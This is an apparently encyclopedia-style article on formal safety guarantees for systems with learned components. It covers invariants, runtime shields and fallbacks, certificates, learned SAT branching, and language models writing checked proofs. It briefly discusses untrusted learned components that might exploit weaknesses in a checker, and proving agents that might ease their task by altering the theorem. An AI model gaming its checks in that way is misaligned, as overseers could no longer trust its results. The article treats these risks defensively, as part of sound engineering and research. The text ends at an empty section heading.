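# Safety guarantees for systems with learned components

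## What is guaranteed and where the learned component can sit

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include neural networks that steer vehicles, recognise pedestrians or suggest steps in a mathematical proof. Engineers use learned components because they often outperform hand-written rules, but nobody can tell by reading a trained network what it will do on every input. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs and machines, offers a way to use these components where a failure could injure someone. Engineers usually treat the learned component as untrusted and build the rest of the system so that a stated safety property holds whatever the component does. In some cases they can instead prove that the component itself has the property they need.

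### A car in a crosswind

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a car driving along a straight road while a crosswind pushes it sideways. Boyer and colleagues had already solved the problem for a conventional controller, which Daggitt and colleagues replace with a neural network. At each time step, the network takes the current and previous sensor readings of the car's sideways position and returns a change in sideways velocity. In *Vehicle* (2022), an earlier paper on the same example, the road is 6 units wide and the network has three layers and over 20,000 nodes. The car must never leave the road as long as the wind shifts by at most 1 unit per step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25.

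Suppose the network steers well everywhere except on one tiny patch of inputs, a square with sides of 0.001 units. While the car is on the road, the pairs of readings fill a square with sides of 6.5 units, so a million random tests have about a 98% chance of missing the patch. If the network's output inside the patch is 5 units away from the right correction, the car leaves the road one step later, whatever the wind. Test drives may be even less likely to find the patch, because a car that steers well spends its time near the middle of the road and the patch may lie at the edge, where only a run of strong gusts would take the car.

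Failures of this kind occur in practice. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, analysed two networks trained in a simulator to drive on a highway and found numerous situations in which the networks choose an unsafe action. They point out that such analysis can uncover behaviour that is "empirically invisible", for instance because of limits in the simulator. A good score for the network also does not determine how the whole vehicle behaves. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, stress that information can be lost or distorted at each boundary as it passes from sensors through perception and planning to physical action.

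### Specification, model, invariant and trusted base

A specification states exactly what must always, or never, happen. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines the term strictly as a formula in a logic fixed in advance. For the car, the formula is |p| < 3 at every step, where p is the distance from the middle of the road. "The car drives well" is not a specification, because no procedure could determine whether a given drive satisfies it.

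The road condition is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Any failure occurs at a definite moment, and a recording of the drive up to that moment proves it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, e.g., that the car arrives. No finite recording can refute it, because the car might still arrive later. A mechanism that blocks bad actions can enforce safety properties, but this does not ensure liveness, since a car that never leaves its garage meets the road condition without ever arriving.

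Proofs apply to a model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. For the car, let w be the wind, v the sideways velocity, s the sensor reading and c the network, and let a prime mark the value one step later:

- w′ = w + g, where the gust g lies between −1 and 1;
- p′ = p + v + w′;
- s′ = p′ + e, where the sensor error e lies between −0.25 and 0.25;
- v′ = v + c(s′, s).

Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that differential equations would describe the motion better and use discrete steps for simplicity.

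An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so that it holds for ever. The condition |p| < 3 is not an invariant on its own: a car close to the edge and moving outwards satisfies it now and breaks it a step later. Three inequalities together will do, namely |p| < 3, |s − p| ≤ 0.25 and |p + v + w| < 2. The sum p + v + w is the position that the car would reach next if the wind held steady. To preserve these inequalities the network has to satisfy a condition that Daggitt and colleagues isolate: whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

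|c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

In other words, the output must stay within 1.25 of the ideal correction s − 2s′. The next position is p + v + w plus a gust of at most 1, so it is less than 3 from the middle. The new sensor error is at most 0.25 by assumption. By the equations of the model, the new value of p + v + w equals (s − p) − 2(s′ − p′) plus the network's departure from the ideal correction, so its absolute value is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 2. All three inequalities therefore hold again. A car that starts at rest in the middle of the road in still air satisfies them, so it stays on the road for a drive of any length. Verification researchers call this an infinite time-horizon guarantee.

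The arithmetic also shows how much the network's task depends on the assumptions. The margin of 1.25 is the half-width of 3 minus 1 for the gust and 0.75 for sensor errors. If the sensor could be wrong by 0.5, the margin would shrink to 0.5.

An invariant describes a system whose controller is already chosen, whereas a safe set can be defined before choosing one. A safe set is a set of permitted states in which some choice of actions can keep the system permanently. For example, a car that approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is still moving at full speed 10 metres from the wall, it has not yet crashed, but no action can prevent the collision, so that state lies outside every safe set. Control engineers also call safe sets control invariant sets. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and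 Recursive Feasibility* (2025) computes them for a car that travels at constant speed and can only steer to keep within its lane.

The learned component makes proposals, and a checker accepts or rejects them. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proposal that violates the specification. Soundness alone does not make a checker useful, since one that rejects everything is also sound. Tools that analyse neural networks face this problem. Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a 2026 review of 46 studies, describe methods that take a range of inputs and compute a set that provably contains every output the network can produce from them, often along with outputs it cannot produce. If the whole set satisfies the bound of 1.25, so does the network. If part of the set violates the bound, the network may still satisfy it, so the analysis is inconclusive.

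Finally, the trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the car, it includes the bounds on wind and sensor error, the equations of motion, the software that checks the inductive proof, the separate software that analyses the network, and the link between their results. Daggitt and colleagues recount that in earlier work, Teuber and colleagues had to connect a proof about a system to a proof about its network with pen and paper, so no software checked that the two proofs concerned the same condition. The trusted base also includes computer arithmetic. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, objects that a proof which treats a network's floating-point numbers as real numbers is irrelevant to the network that runs. That objection is too strong when a proof leaves room for rounding error,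 but someone has to show that it does.

### Absolute, probabilistic and statistical guarantees

The theorem guarantees that the car stays on the road under every sequence of gusts and every pattern of sensor errors that the model allows. A gust of 1.5 falls outside the model, so the guarantee no longer holds if one occurs.

A probabilistic guarantee relies on a model that includes chance. Suppose meteorologists can guarantee only that the probability of a gust above 1 is at most one in a billion at each step. Over a million steps, the probability of meeting such a gust is then at most one in a thousand, and so is the probability that the car leaves the road. The conclusion is still a theorem, but it bounds a probability. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) aim for this type of guarantee for AI systems in general. They seek a bound on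 the probability of violating a safety specification, estimated in each context while the system runs, that could be used to block dangerous actions.

Statistical guarantees start from observations. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, measure a network by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it errs on an input drawn from the distribution it meets in use (the operational profile). Testers draw a sample and infer, with a stated confidence, that this probability lies below some limit. The samples have to be large. If failures occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving R miles without one is e^(−λR). *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses this formula to calculate that demonstrating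 a target of 7.1 failures per billion miles, with 95% confidence and a safety factor of 2, requires about 844 million miles without a failure.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares four sets of assumptions and finds that, under one of them, no finite number of further successes would restore an assessor's confidence after a single failure. Concentrating tests on dangerous scenarios can save effort, but testers still need statistics. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) finds that neither scenario-based testing nor accumulating test miles is better in all conditions, and that testers still lack sound rules for deciding when to stop and estimating how much risk remains.

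Bensalem and colleagues favour statistical guarantees because they think existing methods do not deliver provable ones for systems with learned components. They argue that formal analysis can handle only networks of limited size or changes to a limited number of inputs, and that failures in trained networks are "too easy to find" for anyone to hope for a perfect one. This seems right for networks that interpret camera images, partly because nobody can define "pedestrian" mathematically. The argument does not apply to the crosswind controller, which has two inputs and an exact condition to meet. A low failure rate also guarantees less than it may appear to. The bad patch described above makes up about 24 billionths of the input square, so it barely affects an average over inputs, but an attacker who can nudge the sensor reading will steer the car into it.

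### Four places for the learned component

The arrangement that requires least of the learned component has it search for an answer, such as a proof, a program or a design, which a checker examines before anyone uses it. For the crosswind, a learned system could look for a controller and propose the formula s − 2s′. Substituting it into the condition gives 0 < 1.25, which completes the check. The formula then goes into the car without the network. (*Vehicle* acknowledges that its network of 20,000 nodes is overkill for the task.) The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, recommends this approach in general, using powerful networks to write algorithms, then verifying the code and deploying it instead of the networks. The checker and the specification must be trusted, as must the model if the answer concerns a physical system. A bad component can waste any amount of computing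 time and may never find an answer, but it cannot get a wrong one accepted. The arrangement suits problems such as proof search, the standard example, in which answers are hard to find but easy to check and a delay harms nobody.

A component that has to act continually, such as the controller of a car in traffic, cannot wait for a search to succeed. A runtime check can instead examine each command, and a fallback, meaning a simple trusted action or controller, can take over when a command fails. Prebet and colleagues give the example of a simple car whose position p must stay positive and whose controller chooses a velocity v at least once every T seconds. A command is safe if p + Tv > 0, because the position then stays positive until the next decision. If the car is at 2 metres and T is half a second, every velocity above −4 metres per second passes the check. Standing still always passes,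 so a fallback is available in every state the car can reach. Prebet and colleagues describe a method that replaces an unsafe command with the fallback. For networks that assign probabilities to several actions, they also describe a more permissive method that selects the most probable action that passes. Engineers call the checker a shield when they compute it from a model with finitely many states, and a safety filter when it corrects commands in continuous control.

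A runtime check would work for the crosswind car too. The onboard computer evaluates c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s, compares the result with 1.25, and substitutes s − 2s′ if the network's output fails. This takes a few arithmetic operations and no analysis of the network. The trusted base now contains the checker, the fallback, the model and the sensors, and the wiring must give the network no other route to the steering. If the network's output is late, the fallback has to act without it. A bad network can still ruin performance. The fallback in this example is an excellent controller, but on a real road it may be emergency braking. A network whose commands constantly fail the check would then leave the car stopped on the hard shoulder, which preserves safety but not liveness.

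Both the check and the fallback require a known invariant or safe set. The three inequalities for the crosswind car can be derived in a page of algebra, but engineers may be unable to derive equivalent conditions by hand for a walking robot or a group of drones. The learned component can instead supply a certificate, a mathematical object whose validity implies the safety property. A common kind is the barrier function, whose sign separates the states that the system may occupy from those that it must never enter. Engineers train a network to propose one, and a solver then tries to prove, for all states at once, that the system cannot cross the boundary. They have to trust the model, the solver and the theorem that connects the certificate to safety, but not the training. A poor component yields certificates that fail, which lengthens development, or a valid certificate for a very small safe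 set, which would confine a vehicle to crawling speed. This approach is suitable when there is time for a proof before deployment and the state has few enough variables for a solver to handle.

Such a proof holds only for its model, which may also be learned. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* models a car's motion with a neural network trained on a million transitions generated from a textbook equation of vehicle motion. The sets it computes are safe for the network's model of the car. The trusted base must therefore also include the assumptions that the network matches the equation and that the equation matches the vehicle.

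The remaining possibility is to verify the network itself. Daggitt and colleagues split the task in two. Write N for the network, S for the conventional software around it, W for the physical world and Φ for the safety property of the whole. They look for a condition ψ on the network alone such that

ψ(N) holds, and for every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))).

In the crosswind example, ψ is the inequality with the bound of 1.25. A specialised solver proves ψ(N) by numerical analysis of the network, and a theorem prover handles the general implication, which does not involve the network. If engineers retrain the network, they need to repeat only the proof of ψ(N). Other tools analyse the network and its surroundings together. This approach is more automatic, but according to Daggitt and colleagues, it usually yields guarantees only for a bounded period, and performance degrades rapidly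 as the period or the system grows.

A verified network needs no runtime monitor or fallback, which Prebet and colleagues count among the main advantages. The trusted base includes the solver, the model and the arithmetic. A network that violates ψ fails the proof, and its developers have to return to training. One that passes can still drive badly in any respect that ψ leaves out, such as comfort or fuel consumption. There is little dispute about how large the network can be. *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls a model of a few billion parameters very small but still far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle, and Bensalem and colleagues take a similar view of modern networks generally. Difficulty also depends on the number of inputs and the form of the condition. The crosswind network is manageable partly because it has two inputs and a condition made of linear inequalities.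 The highway case involved nonlinear conditions that most network verifiers do not accept, so Prebet and colleagues used a tool built for the purpose.

### Choosing between them

The choice depends largely on whether a proposal can be checked in the time available. A proof checker may take an hour over a theorem, whereas a steering command has to be checked within milliseconds. If there is enough time to check and the search has no outside effects while it runs, there is little reason to trust the learned component with more than searching.

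If the component has to act in real time, the next question is whether a safe fallback exists in every state the system can reach. The car in the toy example can stand still. A car on a highway can usually brake, but only if the checker intervenes while braking still helps, so the checker has to test whether the car will stay in a safe set, not merely whether it has avoided a collision. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback is a controller that keeps it flying, and that controller needs its own proof. Where the safe set is unknown, a learned certificate may provide it.

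Without a fallback, the guarantee depends on whether the network is small enough to analyse and its task exact enough to specify. Different arrangements can often use the same condition. Prebet and colleagues derive a single formula from their proof and use it to monitor the controller, to restrict its choice of actions and to verify networks in advance. In the crosswind case, a proof before the drive can likewise establish the inequality with the bound of 1.25 for all inputs, or a check during the drive can establish it for one input at a time. A team can therefore begin with a runtime check and remove it if a proof later succeeds.

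Some components fail on all three counts. A large network that labels camera images has no easy way to check its labels, no obvious fallback label and far too many nodes. Designers then have only statistical evidence for the component, unless they change the system around it. Zheng and colleagues propose such a change for large language and vision models. The models would produce explicit scene descriptions, plans or draft specifications, which other software can check wherever correctness has a formal definition. At runtime, a monitor would watch the learned controller, and a verified controller would take over when a constraint is violated. Engineers call this pairing the Simplex architecture.

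### Guarantees that hold for any heuristic

Mathematical research on highly capable AI agents offers a more general formulation. *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) questions whether writing a transparent algorithm for intelligence would ensure safety. *Modeling versus Implementation*, a LessWrong post that Cole Wyeth published soon afterwards in 2025, contrasts theories of agents that researchers hope to turn into code with theories meant to predict how agents would behave. In a comment on that post, a reader, very probably the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, replaces the contrast with a spectrum of four levels. At level 1, researchers prove theorems about the exact algorithm that runs. At level 2, the theorems are about an idealised algorithm that the real code follows closely. At level 3, the idealised algorithm only inspires the code, which relies heavily on heuristics.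 At level 4, the theory describes something that no computer could run.

The commenter then asks how an algorithm can remain at level 1 or 2 if it contains heuristics, meaning parts that work well for reasons nobody can prove. One option is to conjecture that the heuristic has the required properties and support the conjecture with tests. This evidence is empirical, so the objections already raised against a good test record apply. Another option is to have the heuristic provide a formal certificate of validity with each suggestion. If the checker is sound, every suggestion it accepts is valid according to the specification. This does not guarantee that the heuristic will ever produce an acceptable suggestion, or that valid suggestions are the ones people needed.

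A further proposal treats the heuristic as an oracle, a black box that the surrounding algorithm may consult, and seeks a bound on regret. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, another forum post, defines Bayesian regret as the difference between the expected utility that an agent attains and the expected utility that a reference agent attains. Usually the reference is an ideal agent. The commenter suggests a fixed and simple policy, such as doing nothing, and a bound of the form

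U(reference policy) − U(system with oracle O) ≤ ε, for every oracle O,

where U is expected utility and ε a small number. The system would then be at most slightly worse than doing nothing, however bad the heuristic, though the commenter allows that the proof may need a weak assumption about the oracle's computational complexity. A runtime check with a fallback is a familiar special case, with the fallback as the reference policy.

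The safety that such a bound provides depends on the reference policy and on U. Doing nothing is a safe reference policy for a program that proposes theorems, but a car that never corrects its course in a crosswind leaves the road, so a guarantee of doing no worse is worthless there. If U is −1 when the specification fails and 0 otherwise, the system is at most ε more likely to fail than the reference policy. If U also rewards useful work, the bound can still hold when the risk of disaster rises, because a gain in usefulness can offset it. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the system achieves anything.

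To compete with a good policy rather than just with inaction, a learner has to explore, and exploration can be fatal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) says theorists commonly rule this out by assuming that actions do not affect future inputs, that no action is irreversible, or that the environment resets after each episode. None of these assumptions holds for a car on a public road. *New paper* (2019), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Kosoy's regret bound for environments that contain traps and never reset. The bound relies on an external advisor to whom the algorithm occasionally delegates an action, so the advisor becomes part of the trusted base.

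The commenter's last suggestion, labelled "very fresh" and speculative, applies if no guarantee can cover every oracle. One might still prove that the system is safe with high probability when the oracle's answers are random. That alone would tell us little about trained networks, because their answers are not random and training could steer a network towards outputs that exploit a weakness in the surrounding algorithm. The commenter therefore considers pseudorandom oracles, whose answers no algorithm in some class C1 can distinguish from random ones, and then any oracle that computes within a class C2 and may consult a pseudorandom oracle. The comment sketches the form a safety theorem for these oracles might take, but does not provide one. Such a theorem would cover more heuristics if C1 were smaller or C2 larger. It would give no formal guarantee for a heuristic outside the class, though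 the commenter would count it as some evidence that the overall design is robust.

Someone replied in the same thread that it is unrealistic to expect anything better than levels 3 and 4. The participants were thinking of superhumanly intelligent agents, for which nobody has a complete specification or a trustworthy model of the environment. For the crosswind car, both the specification and the model fit on half a page, and Daggitt and colleagues have used four different theorem provers to prove the safety of the car, including its neural network.

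## Letting a learned heuristic search and checking the answer

A logical formula with 300 yes-or-no variables has 2^300 possible assignments, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows a method that quickly finds an assignment that makes the formula true for every formula that has one. But a program can check a proposed assignment by substituting the values and reading through the formula once. Finding an assignment that makes a formula true, or showing that none exists, is called the satisfiability problem (SAT). Engineers translate many questions about circuits and programs into SAT.

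Learned heuristics suit problems like this because their mistakes do limited damage. In some systems, a checker can examine the finished answer, as with the formula proposed for the crosswind car, so a bad heuristic only slows the search or yields no answer. In other systems, the heuristic only chooses among options that the surrounding algorithm handles correctly in any order, so a bad choice lengthens the search but cannot change its result.

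### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used the fact that a proof is easier to check than to find to let an operating system run untrusted code. The system's designers publish a safety policy, which includes a precondition describing what holds when the untrusted program starts. The program's supplier sends it with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system uses the program's instructions to derive the exact statement that the proof must establish, and then checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the program runs at full speed with no further checks.

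One of their examples is a table whose entries each consist of a tag and a data word. A program may read both words of its own entry, but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. Suppose a program loads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise writes the data word. Working backwards through the instructions, the system derives two conditions: the program may read the tag, and if the tag is not zero, it may write the data word. Both follow directly from the policy. If the programmer forgets to test the tag, the system instead has to prove that the program may always write the data word, and no valid proof of that exists. Tampering with the program in transit goes undetected only if the altered version still obeys the policy.

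Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic, and checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Finding the proofs was harder. Their software found them automatically for the filters, but they regarded automating this step in general as one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. Learned components can help find proofs, because the checker does not depend on where a proof came from.

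Linux researchers have revived the idea. Users can load small programs into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, once a built-in analyser has found them safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the analyser rejects. The program writes two records consecutively into an 800-byte buffer. If the first takes up u bytes, the second may take up at most 800 − u, so the program never writes past byte 800. The analyser tracks the two sizes separately, each as a range from 0 to 800, then adds the ranges and concludes that the program might reach byte 1600. A solver outside the kernel can produce a 33-step, 852-byte proof that the program stays within the buffer, and a checker inside the kernel verifies the proof. Safety therefore depends on the checker being correct, not the solver. Cai and colleagues found 13 errors in an earlier checker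 and replaced it with one that they proved correct.

### Learned branching in solvers

A SAT formula is usually a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several variables to have a stated value. Tönshoff and Grohe (2025), in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, set out the basic search procedure:

1. Simplify the formula by filling in every value that a clause forces.
2. If no clauses remain, report "satisfiable". If some clause can no longer be met, report "unsatisfiable".
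3. Otherwise pick a variable x and solve the formula again, once with x true and once with x false. The original formula is satisfiable if either version is.

The learned component acts only in step 3. A conventional solver gives each variable a score and picks the one with the highest. Tönshoff and Grohe multiply the score by a weight from a neural network, which also suggests whether to try true or false first. The solver reports "unsatisfiable" only after both the true and false versions have failed, so the weights cannot affect the verdict, but they can greatly affect how long it takes. If a formula contains a contradiction among 20 of its variables, and a solver following only these steps starts by splitting on ten unrelated ones, it may have to rediscover the same contradiction in each of 2^10 = 1,024 branches. Modern solvers avoid much of this repetition by deriving a new clause from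 each dead end, but the order in which they pick variables still affects the time.

That argument holds only if the solver's code is correct, and solvers are large programs. A certificate makes it possible to check the answer without relying on that code. If the answer is "satisfiable", the certificate is the assignment. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", the solver writes a proof log, a list of clauses ending in a contradiction, in which each clause follows from earlier ones by an easily checked step. For the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or c" and "not a or not c", the log needs two lines. The first line is "a", because if a were false, the first clause would force b to be true and the second would force it to be false. The second line is the contradiction, because if a is true, the last two clauses require c to be both true and false. A separate program can check each line,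 and the check doesn't depend on how the solver found the line or in what order it searched.

The annual SAT Competition has required such proofs in its main track since 2016, as Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues note in *Certifying Incremental SAT Solving*. The competition's *Output Format* lists the checkers that entrants can use, several of which are formally verified. Under its *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, one wrong answer or invalid certificate disqualifies an entrant.

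Checking a certificate takes little time relative to its length, but proof logs can be very long. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, point out that certificates of unsatisfiability can grow exponentially with the formula (unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most theorists believe is false), and that the largest at recent competitions are approaching a terabyte. One response is to check each step while the solvers are still running. In SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026), a research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology announced the first formally verified checker that does this for solvers spread over many machines.

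The gains from learned branching depend heavily on the problems. Tönshoff and Grohe more than doubled the speed of solvers in some cases. Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *SAT-ACT*, trained a network by stopping a solver in mid-search, trying several choices from the same point and comparing how much work each led to. The solver could then call the network at most five times per problem. On three families of generated problems, the number of dead ends fell by 42%, 21% and 44%. On the 400 problems of the 2025 competition, the guided solver solved 256 and the unguided one 253. Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, likewise found large speed-ups on random problems but none on hard industrial ones, partly because the solver's own heuristics soon overwrite the network's order. A bad heuristic in this setting lengthens the search.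 For example, an older learned method that Sun and colleagues also tested increased the number of dead ends by 1.5% on one family.

Researchers have since given learned components a much larger role, which makes the proof log essential. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), language models write parts of the solver's code. Because faulty code could skip a branch and report "unsatisfiable" too early, the researchers run every such verdict through a proof checker. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes agents that rewrite whole solvers under correctness checks. Starting from five solvers from 2024, the agents produced a family that outperformed the winners of the 2025 competition.

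Branch-and-bound works on the same principle and is common in neural network verification. Many networks consist of units that output max(0, z) for an input z, so each unit is either active (z is positive) or inactive. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every unit, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse, but N units have up to 2^N combinations of states. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use a network with two units as an illustration. Its output is

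−max(0, 2x₁) + max(0, x₁ − x₂),

where x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the question is whether the output can fall to −0.5. If the unit with input 2x₁ is inactive, x₁ is at most 0, so x₁ − x₂ is at most 0 as well. The other unit is then also inactive, the output is 0, and the verifier can close the branch without another split. Starting from the other unit is less informative: if that one is inactive, the first may still be in either state, and the verifier has to split again. Both orders eventually find that the answer is yes (the inputs 0.3 and 0.7 give −0.6).

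Swisa and Katz trained an agent to choose the splits and tested it on networks that give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. Average verification time fell by 5.88% to 56.20%, with the largest gains on the harder queries. The agent can choose any unit that the verifier has not yet fixed, but the verifier closes a branch only after a calculation that provably covers every input in it.

### Neural networks as proofs about hardware

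A network can also be the certificate. A hardware design, such as a display controller, moves from state to state with each clock tick and may run indefinitely. To prove a liveness property, engineers look for a ranking function, which assigns a whole number to each state so that the number falls at every tick when the desired event does not occur. A whole number that starts at 14 can fall at most 14 times before it reaches zero, so the event must eventually occur.

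Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, in *Neural Model Checking*, a paper from 2024, illustrate this with a buffer controller. A counter c rises from 0 (empty) to 7 (full), falls back to 0 and starts again, and a bit m records whether the buffer is filling (1) or emptying (0). The claim is that the buffer will always become full again. A small network computes the rank

V = 8 + clamp(14m − 2c) + clamp(c) − clamp(14m),

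where clamp replaces negative numbers by 0 and numbers above 15 by 15. With the buffer empty and m still at 0, V is 8. One tick later c and m are both 1, and V is 8 + 12 + 1 − 14 = 7. It continues to fall by 1 at each tick and reaches 1 when the buffer is full. Just after that, with c = 6 and m = 0, it is 14 and starts to fall again. V is thus one more than the number of ticks until the buffer is next full. The jump from 1 to 14 is harmless, because it happens only when the buffer has just been full.

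Giacobbe and colleagues train such networks on random runs of the design. A solver then looks for any state, including states that never came up in training, from which a single tick breaks the rule. Checking single ticks is enough, because a run of any length can break the rule only at one of its ticks. If the solver finds a violation, the procedure adds it to the training data and retrains the network. If the solver proves that there is none, the property holds forever. The trusted base includes the solver, the theorem about ranking functions, and the translation of the design and the specification into logic.

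They tested the method on 194 tasks from ten designs, including an LCD controller, a seven-segment display, a VGA video controller and a serial transmitter, with a limit of five hours per task. It completed 93% of the tasks, compared with 80% for the leading commercial tool and 60% and 29% for two academic ones, nuXmv and ABC. It was faster than both academic tools on 67% of the tasks, at least 10 times faster on 34% and at least 100 times faster on 4%. But training never succeeded for the VGA controller, so the method proved nothing about it. On the serial transmitter, the neural method took a few minutes, while the conventional tools took less than a second.

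A ranking function cannot prove a safety property, which needs an invariant. In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues get both a ranking function and an invariant from one network by adding a threshold κ. The states with a rank of at most κ form the invariant, and the solver checks that they include every starting state, that no tick leads out of them and that the rank falls when it should. In one example, a counter starts at 0 and must keep signal a on until it reaches 60, when signal b comes on. The rank counts down from 61 to 1. The threshold is necessary because the design also has states in which both signals are off, and the certificate must show that the counter cannot reach any of them before b comes on.

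The later, 2025 version finds the network's weights with a constraint solver instead of the usual gradual adjustment. It first tries a linear function and adds neurons only if that fails. The table shows how many tasks each tool completed within five hours, on eleven designs.

| Property | Tasks | Neural method | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
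| Liveness only | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both together | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |

On properties that combine safety and liveness, the neural method beat the fastest competitor on 61% of the tasks. It was at least 100 times faster on 43% and at least 10,000 times faster on 27%. It offers little for pure safety properties, because conventional tools already solve nearly all of those tasks, most of them within a second. The designs are textbook-sized, as Giacobbe and colleagues acknowledge, so the speed-ups may not carry over to industrial chips. On pure liveness properties, the 2025 method completed every task on nine of the eleven designs, including the VGA controller. It completed only 14 of 25 tasks on one of the remaining designs and none of 16 on the other.

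### Language models that write invariants, proofs and code

Programs with loops need invariants too, and a language model can propose them. Consider a loop over whole numbers, with n at least 0:

- start with x = 0 and y = n;
- while x < n, add 1 to x and subtract 1 from y.

The specification is that y = 0 when the loop ends. A checker tests whether a proposed invariant holds at the start, whether each pass through the loop preserves it, and whether it implies the specification once x ≥ n.

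Suppose the model proposes y ≥ 0. This is true throughout every run, but the checker rejects it and returns a counterexample: with n = 1, x = 0 and y = 0, the loop condition holds, and after one more pass y is −1. No run ever reaches that state, but the proposed invariant does not rule it out. (The condition |p| < 3 for the car in a crosswind failed for the same reason.) The model then adds x + y = n, which excludes the counterexample, and all three tests succeed. At the start, x + y = 0 + n = n. Each pass leaves the sum unchanged, and since x < n before the pass, y is at least 1 and cannot become negative. At the end, x is at least n, so y = n − x is at most 0, which together with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0. If the model had kept proposing invariants that failed, the loop would have remained unproved.

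The same cycle works for longer proofs, where it helps to report exactly which part failed. In *ProofSketcher*, Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh (2026) have a language model outline a proof, and a small trusted program expands each step into precise statements to be proved. If a step fails, the model receives the reason, such as a missing lemma, and edits only that step. For comparison, they list results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model that writes proofs for the proof assistant Lean. It proved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics, and 37.1% of those in ProofNet, which covers university mathematics.

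By 2026 language models were proving properties of software in commercial use. GPU kernels are short, heavily optimised programs that do the arithmetic of neural networks on graphics processors. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a program computes the same function as a simple reference version. Fixed software, not a language model, translates the program into Lean and states the theorem, so the language-model agent writing the proof cannot make its task easier by changing the theorem. Lean must first verify that no two threads interfere with each other's data. The agent then divides the program into segments, proves that the division leaves the program's meaning unchanged, and proves that the segments together match the reference. After each failed attempt, the agent receives Lean's error messages.

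One of their examples is a matrix multiplication of about 300 lines that is missing one barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for one another. Without it, one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. The program can still pass every test if the GPU happens to run the threads in a harmless order. But the proof fails, and the failure identifies two threads that use the same memory cell.

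The success rate depended mostly on the language model. On twelve single-operation kernels, GLM 5.3 proved ten in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's processors, whereas two weaker models proved three. On five more complicated kernels, Opus 5.5 proved all five and GLM 5.3 proved one. Opus 5.5 read an average of 107 million tokens (word fragments) per kernel. Every failure in these tests was a proof that ran out of attempts or budget. Zhang and colleagues also made 42 faulty kernels by changing one detail of a correct one, and their system rejected all of them.

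The system verified nine of ten kernels from widely used software and rejected the tenth because two threads access the same cell without a barrier. This conflict is harmless because the program discards the value it reads, but the system rejects all such conflicts. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the kernels before verifying them, which in most cases changed their meaning slightly, for example by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so rounding errors are left to ordinary testing.

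Other projects report similar progress with more human help. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used a template and human guidance to write about 6,000 lines of proof that a step of a compiler preserves the meaning of every program that terminates. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), a coding agent wrote a complete solver for one logical theory, and the solver handled nearly as many benchmark problems as mature solvers. The hardest part was getting it to produce proofs that Lean accepts. It still fails to do so on some problems, which leaves users with no proof to support an answer from code that no human wrote.

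*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) takes the division of labour furthest. Agents wrote both the checkers and the proofs that the checkers are correct, and no human reviewed the code or the proofs. People set the goals, and they had to review the specifications themselves because a proof assistant will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### Path search with a learned estimate

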